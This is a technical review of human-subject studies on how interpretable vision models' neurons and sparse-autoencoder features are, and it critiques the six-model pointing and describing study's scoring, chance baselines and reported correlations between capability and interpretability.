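Neurons are still more interpretable than random directions, at least by an automatic count of concept detectors, though less interpretable than directions that researchers choose by analysing the activations. The random rotation that removed 80% of AlexNet's concept detectors comes from the Network Dissection project, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that the number of detectors fell steadily as the rotation grew. Rotating the layer would have made no difference if typical directions were as interpretable as neurons. The neurons'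 advantage over random directions explains how people could get about 80% of trials right on neurons even though neurons are a poor basis for comparing models.

### Which earlier conclusions still hold

The finding that photographs explain units better than synthetic images still holds. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, photographs did better even when participants saw no weakly activating references, so elimination can't account for the result.

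People's scores still fall sharply when the query images are less extreme, but some of the drop may come from losing the shortcut of ruling out the wrong image. Zimmermann and colleagues moved both query images away from the ends of the ranking, which made the wrong image harder to rule out as well as the right one harder to recognize.

The nine-model study's main finding, that scale brought no large gain in interpretability, probably holds for neurons. The study's threshold for practical relevance is a 10-point difference in scores, which equals a 20-point difference in the percentage of units people understand under the simple formula for guessing. Two models that both score 80% would differ by that much if the baseline from elimination were 50% for one and 67% for the other. The two baselines that Colin and colleagues measured, 53.6% and 60.0%, are much closer together, although the other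 seven models' baselines could fall outside that range.

The same finding may not extend to features, because the basis study covered only one of the nine models, ResNet-50. Rankings based on a few points, such as ResNet-50 over ViT-B, are unreliable whichever unit the test examines.

The 835-model trend, in which more accurate models scored lower, is the result most vulnerable to both flaws because the models differ so little. In the pairs that researchers have checked, both flaws made the newer network look worse by comparison. Elimination helped people more on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/32, and testing neurons hid ResNet50's lead over VGG16. If this pattern is common, newer and more accurate models would get lower scores even if people could understand their features just as well. Colin and colleagues therefore used features from sparse autoencoders in their six-model comparison and asked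 people to point to or describe them, with no second image to rule out.

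## Pointing and describing: a test without wrong answers to eliminate

In the six-model study, one group of participants pointed to features in new photographs and another group described them in words.

In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) first tried the pointing task on three DINO-family models. Colin and colleagues then extended it to two supervised transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16), DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, and added the writing task. All of these models are Base-size except the smaller ViT-S/16.

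### Which features people judged

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the patch activations from the end of each model. For the supervised models, this was the layer just before the classifier.

Each dictionary held thousands of features, and many of them hardly affect what the model recognizes. To find the ones that matter, the researchers trained a linear classifier on ImageNet on top of each frozen model. For a given image, they calculated the importance of feature j as

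$$I_j = z_j \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j},$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's activation and the derivative is the amount by which the class score y rises per unit of activation. A feature with an activation of 3 that adds 0.5 to the score per unit has an importance of 1.5. One with an activation of 10 that adds only 0.05 per unit has an importance of 0.5, although it is much more active.

They then grouped ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 559 broader classes, drew one random image from each, and used the same images for every model. For each image they took the model's three most important features, which gives 559 × 3 = 1,677 trials per model. If an image shows a mud turtle, for example, participants judge what CLIP uses to recognize that turtle, what DINOv2 uses, and so on. This is a fairer comparison than drawing features at random from each model, because random features might be unrelated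 to each other.

The researchers left out dense features, which are active on most images and, in their view, don't represent any specific concept. A model may still rely on these features, but the study doesn't measure how well people understand them.

Some features were important for several images, so the number of different features was smaller than 1,677, ranging from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B, or 7% and 17% of the 7,680 features in each dictionary. Each CLIP feature came up about three times on average, so a single easy or difficult one affects CLIP's score more than it would another model's.

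Selecting features with an ImageNet classifier may also favour the supervised models. They were trained to predict human-made classes, and the tested layer feeds directly into that prediction, so their most important features may match things people have names for. A foundation model may also have features for depth, layout or printed text, but this procedure would seldom select them because they rarely help to distinguish ImageNet classes. The study is best read as a test of how well people understand the features a model uses to recognize objects.

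### Why so many features

Testing every feature of six models thoroughly would have taken far too many answers, so the researchers had to choose between testing a few features thoroughly and testing many with only a few answers each.

Suppose they collect N answers in total, spread evenly over F features. The average over the answers then has an expected squared error of

$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N},$$

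where $\sigma_f$ is how much features truly differ from each other and $\sigma_e$ is the noise in a single answer. The budget fixes N, so the only way to reduce the error is to increase F. For a model's average, the best design is one answer per feature.

Colin and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a pilot study of 80 DINOv2 neurons. They recomputed the average from random subsets and found that it typically deviated from the full result by 0.029 with 10 neurons, 0.014 with 30 and 0.006 with 60. The last figure is misleadingly low because the 60 neurons make up three quarters of the 80 they are compared with. If the 60 came from a much larger population, the same spread would imply an error of about 0.013, which strengthens the case for testing more features.

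The study can't reliably score any single feature. Of the 13,400 responses the researchers analysed, 4,470 were descriptions, which leaves about 8,930 clicks for 10,062 planned trials. Most pairs of feature and image therefore had one usable click at best. If that click missed, the feature may be hard to understand, or the participant may have made a mistake.

### From a click to a score

Participants saw the new photograph below the feature's synthetic visualization, top-activating images and heatmaps. The instructions called these three kinds of picture "hints" and said that the feature might not be about the main object.

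The new photograph was the one for which the model had used the feature, so it did not have to come from the extreme end of the feature's ranking. This makes the test more realistic than the standard forced-choice task. But the feature was always present, so participants never had to decide whether it was there. Someone who mistakenly thinks a wheel detector responds to anything round will still click on a bicycle's wheel and score highly.

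To score a click, the researchers made a RISE heatmap of the new photograph and smoothed it, so that each location reflects a small region instead of one pixel. Let p be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than the value at the click, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score, in a slightly simplified form, is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{2} + \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{2(1 - p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

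The lowest pixels score close to 0, a pixel at the mean scores 0.5, and the highest pixel scores 1. If the mean is at the 60th percentile, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.3/0.8 = 0.875, and one at the 30th scores 0.3/1.2 = 0.25.

The heatmap doesn't quite match the task, because RISE marks what the feature depends on, which may not be where the feature is active. For example, a feature can be active on a turtle's shell partly because of the water around it. Since the autoencoder works on individual patches, the researchers could also have scored clicks against the feature's activation on each patch.

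### A score of 0.5 is not chance

In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a conference abstract on the pointing results, Colin, Oliver and Serre give the chance level as 50%. Colin and colleagues also wrote in the May version of the six-model paper that a person who clicks at random scores 0.5 on average, whether the feature is focal or diffuse. That is wrong in general, and they dropped the sentence from later versions.

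A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile of the heatmap, provided that few pixels have exactly the same value. With probability $p_\mu$ it lands below the mean, where scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and average 0.25. Otherwise it lands above the mean, where they average 0.75. The expected score is therefore

$$E[s] = 0.25\,p_\mu + 0.75\,(1 - p_\mu) = 0.75 - \frac{p_\mu}{2}.$$

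This equals 0.5 only when the mean sits at the median.

| Percentile of the mean | Average score of a random click | Score of a click at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 40th | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 50th | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 60th | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 80th | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Focal features tend to be in the lower rows. A small bright spot on a dark background pulls a heatmap's mean above most of its pixels, so a random click scores less than 0.5, and so does a click at the median. Even a good click loses points, because a click at any given percentile between the extremes scores lower as the mean's percentile rises.

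The researchers adjusted the score to make focal and diffuse features comparable. But the raw percentile p already averages 0.5 for random clicks on either kind, and the adjustment removes that property. An adjusted score of 0.5 still means that the participant clicked somewhere with average importance, but it can't be used as the score expected from guessing.

### Clicking on the main object

Real participants who don't understand a feature will probably click on the photograph's subject, such as the turtle, rather than at random. ImageNet photographs usually have an obvious subject, and the researchers chose the features that contributed most to recognizing it, so many of the heatmaps should be bright somewhere on the subject. Participants could score well above 0.5 by clicking there without understanding the feature.

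The warning in the instructions may discourage this, but measuring how much it matters would require a control group that sees the new photographs without explanations, or with explanations of unrelated features. That group's score would be the baseline. No version of the study includes such a group, from the workshop paper on the DINO models to the October 2026 revision of the six-model paper.

This omission is surprising because Colin and colleagues had criticized the forced-choice test after running this kind of control on it. The baseline may also be high, as it was in the earlier test with partly covered photographs. In that test, people beat chance without any reference images, and so did a rule based only on the main object.

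A high baseline would make every model look more interpretable than it is. It would distort the ranking only if it differed between models, which is quite possible. For example, if one model's heatmaps cover whole animals and another's cover ears or patches of grass, a person who always clicks on the middle of the animal will score higher on the first model.

The existing clicks could provide a partial check without new participants. Each photograph comes with three features per model, so the researchers could score a click meant for one feature against the heatmap of another. If the scores hardly changed, the clicks would contain little information about the particular feature. Even imperfect understanding should produce some drop, and overlapping features would make the result harder to interpret. When the May version appeared, Colin and colleagues had not released the responses but said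 they would once the paper was accepted.

### Scoring a description

For the writing task, the researchers sorted each model's features by localizability, divided them into ten equal groups and drew about 30 from each, so that the sample of about 300 features per model included both easy and difficult ones. They collected 4,470 descriptions, two or three for each feature.

The first measure, plausibility, is how well a description fits the pictures according to CLIP. The researchers took the nine photographs that activate the feature most and cut out a square of 96 × 96 pixels around the brightest point of each heatmap, about a fifth of the image. CLIP turns the description into a vector t and each crop into a vector $c_i$, and plausibility is their average similarity:

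$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \cos(t, c_i).$$

CLIP places texts and images in separate regions of its embedding space, so even an excellent description scores far below 1. Scores ranged from about 0.13 to 0.35. The baseline was 0.19, the average score for a description paired with crops from a different feature.

The crops are meant to reward people for describing the feature and not just the object. In one example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both score 0.312 against full images, but against the crops they score 0.261 and 0.290. Even so, "stingray" gets 71% of the more specific description's lead over the baseline. A participant who sees nine stingrays and writes "stingray" can therefore score fairly well without knowing which part of the animal matters.

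CLIP is both the scorer and one of the six models under test, so the researchers repeated the scoring with other models. They argue that using the same scorer throughout keeps its biases constant, but those biases can still affect some models more than others. If CLIP is worse at matching words to textures than to objects, a model with many texture features will get lower scores even if people describe those features perfectly.

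The second measure, agreement, appeared in the October version. It uses a language model to judge how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature match in meaning. Agreement doesn't depend on CLIP or on the crops, so it is a useful check on plausibility. But people can agree on a mistake. If a feature responds to dog collars and everyone writes "dog", agreement will be high. Colin and colleagues also give no baseline, so it is hard to say how much descriptions of unrelated features would agree.

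Participants also rated their confidence in each description from 1 to 5, so researchers can find features that people describe confidently but badly.

The researchers present pointing and writing as very different tasks that can confirm each other. Participants do different things in each, but both tasks rely on RISE, which produces the heatmaps that participants study in both, the map that scores the clicks, and the locations of the crops. If RISE is misleading for one model's features, localizability and plausibility could both suffer.

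### The participants

About 440 people took part through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. All were native English speakers with no reported visual impairments, and they used a laptop or desktop computer. Each earned $2.95 for 10 to 13 minutes of work.

The analysis kept 377 participants. They had to succeed on at least four of six practice trials, answer all four attention checks correctly, and finish within three standard deviations of the average time. Of these, 228 did the pointing task, roughly 40 per model, and the other 149 wrote 30 descriptions each. The practice requirement removed some people who found the task difficult, so the scores describe people who can learn to do it.

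The study deliberately used members of the public. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue that researchers should measure understanding in independent evaluators rather than in experts confirming what they already expect. Participants made about 39 clicks in 10 to 13 minutes, including the instructions and practice, so they spent less than 20 seconds on each feature. An engineer who studied the same nine photographs for half an hour might understand features that these participants could not.

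## What the six-model study found, and whether capability predicts it

When Colin and colleagues scored the clicks and descriptions, the supervised ViT-B did better than all four foundation models. The table gives each model's median scores, with localizability multiplied by 100, and participants' average confidence in their descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
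|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The supervised ViT-B leads the foundation models in localizability by a statistically significant 6 to 15 points. The smaller ViT-S has no such lead, since CLIP and DINOv3 are within a point of it. In May 2026, Colin and colleagues wrote that every foundation model fell below both supervised models. By October they had narrowed the claim to the supervised model of the same size. The narrower claim has better support, but it rests on a single supervised model. ViT-S and ViT-B differ by 5.7 points, almost as much as ViT-B and CLIP, so another supervised Base-size model could easily have scored several points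 lower.

The differences in plausibility between models look small because CLIP's similarity scores cover a narrow range. Descriptions of ViT-B's features score 0.083 above the baseline of 0.19, and descriptions of SigLIP's features score 0.063 above it, about three quarters as much. The three measures of understanding give mostly similar results across the models, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.84.

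Individual answers vary far more than the models do. Colin and colleagues use a measure called ε², which is roughly the share of the variation in ranked scores that comes from differences between models. In one of their checks, they call a value of 0.012 negligible. They don't report ε² for localizability, but their test statistic implies about 0.013 if they ran the test on single clicks, or 0.02 if on features. Much of the variation is noise in single clicks, so the true differences between models matter more than these figures suggest. Even so, knowing which model a feature comes from does little to predict whether people will understand it.

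### Confidence without understanding

DINOv2 drew the highest confidence of the six models, but it had the lowest localizability and agreement and the second-lowest plausibility. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can feel more interpretable than it is. They say this deserves attention because researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations.

Across the six models in the table, average confidence correlates only weakly with localizability (0.04), plausibility (0.22) and agreement (0.06). Colin and colleagues report higher correlations, 0.34 for plausibility and 0.30 for agreement. These probably describe individual features, since the model averages don't reproduce them. If so, participants were somewhat more confident about features they described well, but average confidence was almost useless for comparing models.

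People seem to have been about equally confident about every model, including the ones they understood least. The highest and lowest average confidence scores differ by only 0.3 points, and DINOv2 is just 0.07 points ahead of ViT-B, which is too little to call DINOv2 especially misleading. An engineer who browses a model's features and finds them convincing would probably have felt much the same about another model.

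### Did the autoencoders cause the gap?

Participants saw features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a model's activations, so a bad autoencoder could make an interpretable model look opaque. Colin and colleagues checked how much of the variation in activations each autoencoder reconstructed. They also trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start and recalculated localizability using only the features that reappeared. The last column of the table is from a separate check on the heatmaps.

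| Model | Variation reconstructed | Localizability, all features | Reappearing features only | Clicks rescored with HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 71.5% | 80.3 | 80.2 | 69.2 |
| ViT-B | 71.5% | 86.0 | 86.4 | 73.8 |
| DINOv2 | 80.2% | 71.0 | 69.8 | 64.9 |
| DINOv3 | 82.1% | 79.6 | 79.1 | 72.4 |
| CLIP | 72.6% | 79.7 | 76.4 | 72.2 |
| SigLIP | 89.6% | 71.4 | 74.3 | 57.8 |

Unstable features don't explain the gap. The share of features that reappeared in a second dictionary ranged from 50% for CLIP to 84% for DINOv2, whose features were also the hardest to localize. Dropping the unstable features changed no model's score by more than 3.3 points, and the two supervised models still scored highest. The test was lenient, though, because a feature counted as reappearing if its cosine similarity with any feature in the second dictionary was above 0.5, which allows an angle of up to 60 degrees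 between their directions.

Poor reconstruction doesn't explain the gap either, because the autoencoders reconstructed all four foundation models better than the supervised ones. Models that were reconstructed better tended to score lower on localizability and plausibility. The correlations with reconstruction, calculated from the published tables, are −0.76 for localizability and −0.94 for plausibility. Both are stronger than the corresponding correlations with any capability benchmark in the study.

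One possible reason is that ViT-B's autoencoder failed to capture 28% of the variation in its activations, while SigLIP's failed to capture 10%. If the part that is hardest to reconstruct is also the hardest for people to understand, the test left out more of the difficult material for ViT-B, the supervised model, and so was easier for participants than the test for SigLIP.

Colin and colleagues point to two pairs of models as evidence that reconstruction is not the full explanation. ViT-S and ViT-B have nearly identical reconstruction but differ by 5.7 points in localizability, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 differ by almost 9 points with similar reconstruction. A correlation found by searching through tables for six models should also be treated with suspicion. Still, it would be worth repeating the experiment with the number of active features adjusted so that every autoencoder reconstructs the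 same share.

The kind of autoencoder may matter too. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds on patch activations from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard ViT. To score a feature, they gave a language model captions of small image regions and the feature's activation in each region, and asked it to explain what the feature responds to. The language model then used its explanation to predict the feature's activations in other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

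On a subset of ImageNet, SigLIP scored highest with a plain autoencoder, at 0.35, followed by DINOv2 at 0.28 and ViT at 0.21. With an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time, DINOv2 scored 0.43, ViT 0.42 and SigLIP 0.32. All three models scored below 0.1 with a TopK autoencoder, the type used in the six-model study. But this one kept about a fifth of its features active at once, compared with 38 out of 7,680 in the six-model study, so the two TopK autoencoders are hardly comparable.

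These results are weak evidence against the human scores, because Chiaburu and colleagues checked their measure against people on only two features and 14 images, and the correlation of 0.62 had a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87. They also computed the MonoSemanticity score, which rates how alike a feature's activating images are. ViT ranked first and SigLIP last on this score for every combination of autoencoder and dataset. The human scores for plausibility follow the same order, but DINOv2 scored slightly below SigLIP on localizability and agreement. The reversals in the language-model score still show that a ranking of models can depend on the autoencoder, and Colin and colleagues tried only one type.

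### Changing the heatmaps and the language scorers

ViT-B's lead shrank considerably when Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with HSIC heatmaps instead of RISE heatmaps. HSIC measures how strongly a feature's activation depends on whether each part of the image is visible. The two methods usually highlighted similar places, since the brightest point of an HSIC heatmap typically scored between 0.89 and 0.95 on the RISE heatmap for the same image.

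With HSIC, ViT-B is still the most localizable model, and DINOv2 and SigLIP are still the two least localizable. But ViT-S drops below both DINOv3 and CLIP, so the May claim about both supervised models does not hold under this scoring. ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 falls from 6.4 points to 1.4, which could well be noise. With about 1,500 clicks per model, the difference between two medians has a margin of error of roughly 2 points if individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25.

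Colin and colleagues say that the order stays broadly the same, and report a rank correlation of 0.71 between the two sets of scores (p = 0.11). They treat non-significant correlations with capability as evidence of no relationship, and by that standard this result would not count as agreement. The agreement is probably real, but the sample is too small to establish it. The comparison also puts HSIC at a slight disadvantage, because participants had learned each feature from RISE heatmaps.

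The plausibility results are more robust. Six other image-text models rescored all 4,470 descriptions, and all six ranked ViT-B above the four foundation models and SigLIP last. Descriptions of SigLIP's features scored lowest even when SigLIP was the scorer, which is good evidence that the scores weren't simply biased towards models like the scorer. The order in the middle is less certain. CLIP leads the foundation models when CLIP is the scorer, but falls well below both DINO models when the scorer is BLIP, another image-text model. Changing the crop size did not change the ranking.

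### Features chosen for ImageNet

None of these checks changed which features people judged. Those features were the most important ones for an ImageNet classifier, and selecting them this way may favour the supervised models.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that another task would have selected quite different features. Fel, Wang and colleagues extracted 32,000 features from DINOv2 and measured how much each contributed to classification, segmentation and depth estimation. The tasks often had few important features in common. The 50 most important features for segmentation all followed the outlines of objects, while depth estimation used features for perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture.

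Classification relied partly on a stranger kind of feature, which Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere". For several ImageNet classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of these was among the three most important features. It is active on almost every part of the image except the animal, but becomes inactive if the animal is removed. Its meaning is therefore closer to "there is a rabbit, but not here" than to "this is background".

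Choosing the top three features per image is likely to pick up features like these. The six-model study excluded features that were active on more than 10% of all patches, which removed between 7 and 90 per model, but a feature that is active only in rabbit photographs, and everywhere in them except on the rabbit, would pass that filter. RISE works by covering parts of the image, and covering the rabbit switches the feature off, so the heatmap would probably highlight the rabbit. A participant could then click on the rabbit, write "rabbit" with complete confidence and get misleadingly good scores on both tasks.

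If DINOv2 has more of these features than other models, its true interpretability could be even lower than measured. But its outline features might be easy to point to, and a selection based on segmentation would include many more of them. Repeating the experiment with features chosen for segmentation would show whether the supervised advantage extends beyond object recognition.

### The reported correlations with capability

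Colin and colleagues compared the human scores with the models' results on ImageNet classification, ADE20K segmentation and perceptual grouping. The grouping benchmark tests whether patches belonging to the same object can be identified from a model's activations, such as which of two overlapping dogs an ear belongs to. It comes from *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), which reports that this ability does emerge, especially in DINOv2.

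| Benchmark | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | −0.48 (p = 0.33) | −0.60 (p = 0.21) | −0.48 (p = 0.33) |
| ADE20K segmentation | −0.54 (p = 0.27) | −0.77 (p = 0.07) | −0.69 (p = 0.13) |
| Perceptual grouping | 0.12 (p = 0.82) | 0.09 (p = 0.87) | −0.12 (p = 0.82) |

No correlation is significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are uncorrelated and "largely orthogonal". The correlations for perceptual grouping are close to zero, but all six for the other two benchmarks are clearly negative, and the one between segmentation and plausibility is almost −0.8. A reader who saw these figures without the p-values would probably describe them as a trade-off.

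### Recalculating the ImageNet figure

The paper describes its correlations as Spearman's, meaning that they compare the models' ranks and ignore the distances between scores. For six models without ties, Spearman's coefficient is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{35},$$

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The sum of the squared differences is always an even number, so ρ can only take values about 0.06 apart. Around −0.48, the possible values are −0.43 and −0.49. Around 0.12, they are 0.09 and 0.14. The reported figures therefore can't be rank correlations unless some models tied.

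The conference abstract by Colin and colleagues gives the same −0.48 but labels it r, the usual symbol for Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves. It also lists each model's ImageNet accuracy, so readers can check the calculation. The localizability scores below come from the full paper, because the abstract rounds DINOv3's 79.6 to 80.

| Model | Accuracy | Localizability | Product of deviations | Accuracy rank | Localizability rank |
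|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 78.2 | 80.3 | −5.4 | 5.5 | 2 |
| ViT-B | 78.9 | 86.0 | −13.1 | 4 | 1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.0 | 71.0 | −24.3 | 1 | 6 |
| DINOv3 | 83.9 | 79.6 | +5.4 | 2 | 4 |
| CLIP | 78.2 | 79.7 | −4.0 | 5.5 | 3 |
| SigLIP | 80.0 | 71.4 | +3.5 | 3 | 5 |

The average accuracy is 80.5 and the average localizability is 78.0. For each model, the fourth column multiplies its distance from one average by its distance from the other. DINOv2 is 3.5 points above average in accuracy and 7 points below average in localizability, which gives about −24.3. The products add up to −37.8, and Pearson's correlation divides this total by a measure of how spread out the two sets of scores are:

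$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{-37.8}{\sqrt{37.2 \times 167.3}} = -0.48.$$

This matches the published figure. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the ranks, with ViT-S and CLIP sharing ranks 5 and 6:

$$\rho = \frac{-13}{\sqrt{17 \times 17.5}} = -0.75.$$

If unrounded accuracies broke the tie, the rank correlation between accuracy and interpretability would be −0.71 or −0.77, depending on which model was more accurate. Either way, it would be considerably more negative than the correlation in the paper.

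The rank correlation of −0.75 does not justify replacing −0.48 and declaring a trade-off, because ranks treat the 0.1-point gap between CLIP and DINOv3 as equal to the 8.2-point gap between DINOv3 and SigLIP. If DINOv3 had scored 80, the rounded figure given in the abstract, it would have ranked above CLIP and the rank correlation would have been −0.55. Among the other measures, using ranks strengthens the correlation between accuracy and plausibility from the reported −0.60 to −0.72, but slightly weakens the correlation between accuracy and agreement from the reported −0.48 to −0.41.

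The choice of heatmap matters even more. With the clicks rescored using HSIC heatmaps, Pearson's correlation between localizability and accuracy is −0.15 and the rank correlation is −0.23. The same clicks can therefore show anything from a weak to a fairly strong negative relationship, depending on the heatmap and the type of correlation.

### What six models can settle

Six models can be ranked in 720 ways. If accuracy and localizability were unrelated, every pairing of the two rankings would be equally likely, and only 24 of the 720 would give a rank correlation of 0.89 or stronger in either direction. A correlation of 0.89 therefore has a p-value of 0.033, while the next weaker possible value, 0.83, has a p-value above the usual 0.05 limit. The correlation is significant only if the two rankings match or are exact opposites, apart from at most two swaps between neighbours. A correlation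 of −0.75 is not significant, with a p-value of roughly 0.1.

A confidence interval shows how little the sample rules out. The standard method transforms r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, adds and subtracts the margin, and transforms the result back:

$$\operatorname{artanh}(-0.48) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{6-3}} = -0.52 \pm 1.13.$$

On the original scale, the interval for the correlation between accuracy and localizability runs from −0.93 to 0.54, so the true correlation could be almost perfectly negative, zero or moderately positive. For perceptual grouping, the measured correlation is 0.12, but the interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.85, so the result is weak evidence that there is no correlation.

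The study found no significant correlation, but with only six models, we would expect that whether or not a trade-off exists. If the true correlation were −0.5, about what the 835-model comparison found with its computed score, a random sample of six models would give a significant result only about one time in six. The best and worst models also differed by less than 6 points in accuracy, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

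Supervised training, rather than low capability, may explain some of the negative correlation. The two supervised models are near the bottom in accuracy and at the top in localizability, so any effect of supervised training on interpretability will look like an effect of low accuracy. Among the four foundation models alone, the correlation weakens to −0.21, although a correlation across only four models is very weak evidence.

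Comparing pairs of models is more informative, at least about the stronger claims. DINOv2 is 5 points more accurate than ViT-B but 15 points less localizable, and it is still less localizable under HSIC. This refutes the claim that greater capability guarantees greater interpretability. A more capable model is not necessarily harder to understand, either. DINOv3 is as accurate as DINOv2 on ImageNet and better at segmentation in its developers' tests, yet people localized its features 8.6 points better, or 7.5 points better under HSIC. DINOv3 is also nearly 6 points more accurate than CLIP and equally localizable.

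Colin and colleagues illustrate their conclusion with a different comparison, writing that DINOv2 and SigLIP match CLIP's accuracy but score about 8 points lower in localizability. But their abstract lists an accuracy of 84% for DINOv2 and 78.2% for CLIP, so the example fits a trade-off between accuracy and localizability better than it fits their conclusion. Comparing DINOv2 with DINOv3 would have illustrated the conclusion properly.

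These data support only half of Colin and colleagues' phrase "neither a tradeoff nor a free lunch." There is no free lunch, since more accurate models were not reliably easier to understand. But pairs like these can't rule out a trade-off, because more capable models could still tend to be somewhat harder to understand even if some pairs are exceptions.

The study also tests capability over a small range of model sizes. Nearly all the models are Base-size, which keeps size from distorting most of the comparisons but excludes the most capable versions of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between supervised and foundation models could persist or reverse at larger scales. The nine-model study by Zimmermann and colleagues doesn't test larger scales either, because its largest model was about the same size as these.

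Testing more models would not be expensive. Participants in the six-model study earned about $1,300, or a little over $200 per model. At that rate, paying people to judge 30 models would cost about $6,500, before platform fees and the computing needed to prepare the features. If the correlation stayed at −0.48, it would become significant with 18 models.

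## What goes with interpretability: local activations and human-like categories

Benchmark scores poorly predicted which of the six models people understood best, so Colin and colleagues also tested other properties. Two of these tracked the human scores closely: how local a model's features are, and how well the model agrees with people about broad categories.

### Measuring locality

A feature is local if its activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured this by applying the Hoyer measure, H, to the pixels of a heatmap. They had earlier used the same formula to check how closely a feature lines up with a single neuron. H is 1 if a single pixel has all the activation and 0 if every pixel has the same value. The table gives H for four invented heatmaps of 16 pixels each. At that size, H = (4 − r)/3, where r is the sum of the pixel values divided by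 the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Heatmap | Sum | Root of summed squares | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal: a block of four pixels at 1, the rest at 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| The same four bright pixels, scattered | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Diffuse: twelve pixels at 1, four at 0 | 12 | 3.46 | 0.18 |
| Focal on a grey background: a block of four at 1.5, the rest at 0.5 | 12 | 3.46 | 0.18 |

The measure separates the focal heatmap from the diffuse one, but it ignores where the bright pixels are, and it treats a clear spot on a grey background as diffuse.

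Colin and colleagues averaged H over the nine images that activated each feature most, then over each model's features. Across the six models, locality correlated with localizability at 0.91 (p = 0.011), with plausibility at 0.99 (p < 0.001) and with agreement at 0.82 (p = 0.048). These are probably Pearson correlations, as are the paper's correlations with capability, although the paper labels them Spearman's.

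With only six models, even the correlation of 0.91 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.38 to 0.99. The paper also reports 33 correlations between the three human scores and various properties of the models, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Only the correlation between locality and plausibility remains significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

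To check whether bright pixels are grouped together, the researchers compressed each heatmap and measured the file size, since scattered spots take more space to store than one solid patch. Models with more compressible heatmaps tended to be easier to understand, but the correlation was significant only for agreement (−0.88). A completely uniform heatmap also compresses well, so a small file doesn't always mean that bright pixels are grouped together.

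### The same heatmaps on both sides

Locality and localizability both come from RISE heatmaps, which could create a correlation between them. If a feature responds about equally to most of the image, its heatmap will be diffuse, and the peaks will be largely noise because RISE covers parts of the image at random. Clicks will then score badly even if participants understood the feature.

This problem affects the writing task less, and the correlation with locality was even stronger there. Plausibility still depends on RISE to position the crops, and a crop can contain all of a focal feature but only part of a diffuse one. But the order of the models hardly changed when Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions against full images instead. Agreement, which is measured only between descriptions, also rose with locality.

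The clicks are the weaker evidence. The paper doesn't report how locality correlates with clicks rescored using HSIC, the second heatmap method, but the published figures allow an estimate. Locality and plausibility are almost perfectly correlated across these models, and plausibility correlates with the HSIC scores at 0.72. The correlation for locality must therefore be between roughly 0.6 and 0.8. That is noticeably below 0.91 and probably not significant.

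Participants also saw the heatmaps in both tasks, and a focal heatmap shows more precisely which part of the image to look at than a diffuse one does. The link between locality and understanding may therefore hold only for explanations that include heatmaps.

### Single units showed no such link

Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) also expected a unit with a clear peak of activation to be easier to understand than one whose activation is spread out, but they found no such relationship. For each convolutional network, they compared the local contrast in a unit's activation maps with how often people had chosen the right image for that unit. The rank correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.14.

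They also tested whether rarely active units are easier to understand, since such units might respond to something specific. They measured the share of each map that was inactive and the share of images on which the whole map was inactive. Neither measure was meaningfully related to people's scores.

The two studies can both be right, because one compared units within a model and the other compared averages across models. Suppose three models have average localities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and average human scores of 70, 75 and 80. These averages correlate perfectly, but within each model, people might do just as well on diffuse features as on focal ones. Some other difference between the models, such as how they were trained, could explain both sets of averages.

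The tasks differed too. Zimmermann and colleagues' participants chose between two photographs and never saw a heatmap, so they couldn't benefit from a focal activation, and they didn't need to know where in a photograph the unit responded. The study also tested neurons and channels rather than features from a sparse autoencoder.

Colin and colleagues could narrow this down with the data they already have. They report locality only as an average for each model, but they collected clicks on individual features. If focal features are easier to understand, the pattern should appear within each model, with hundreds of data points instead of six.

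### Does DINOv3 owe its score to local training?

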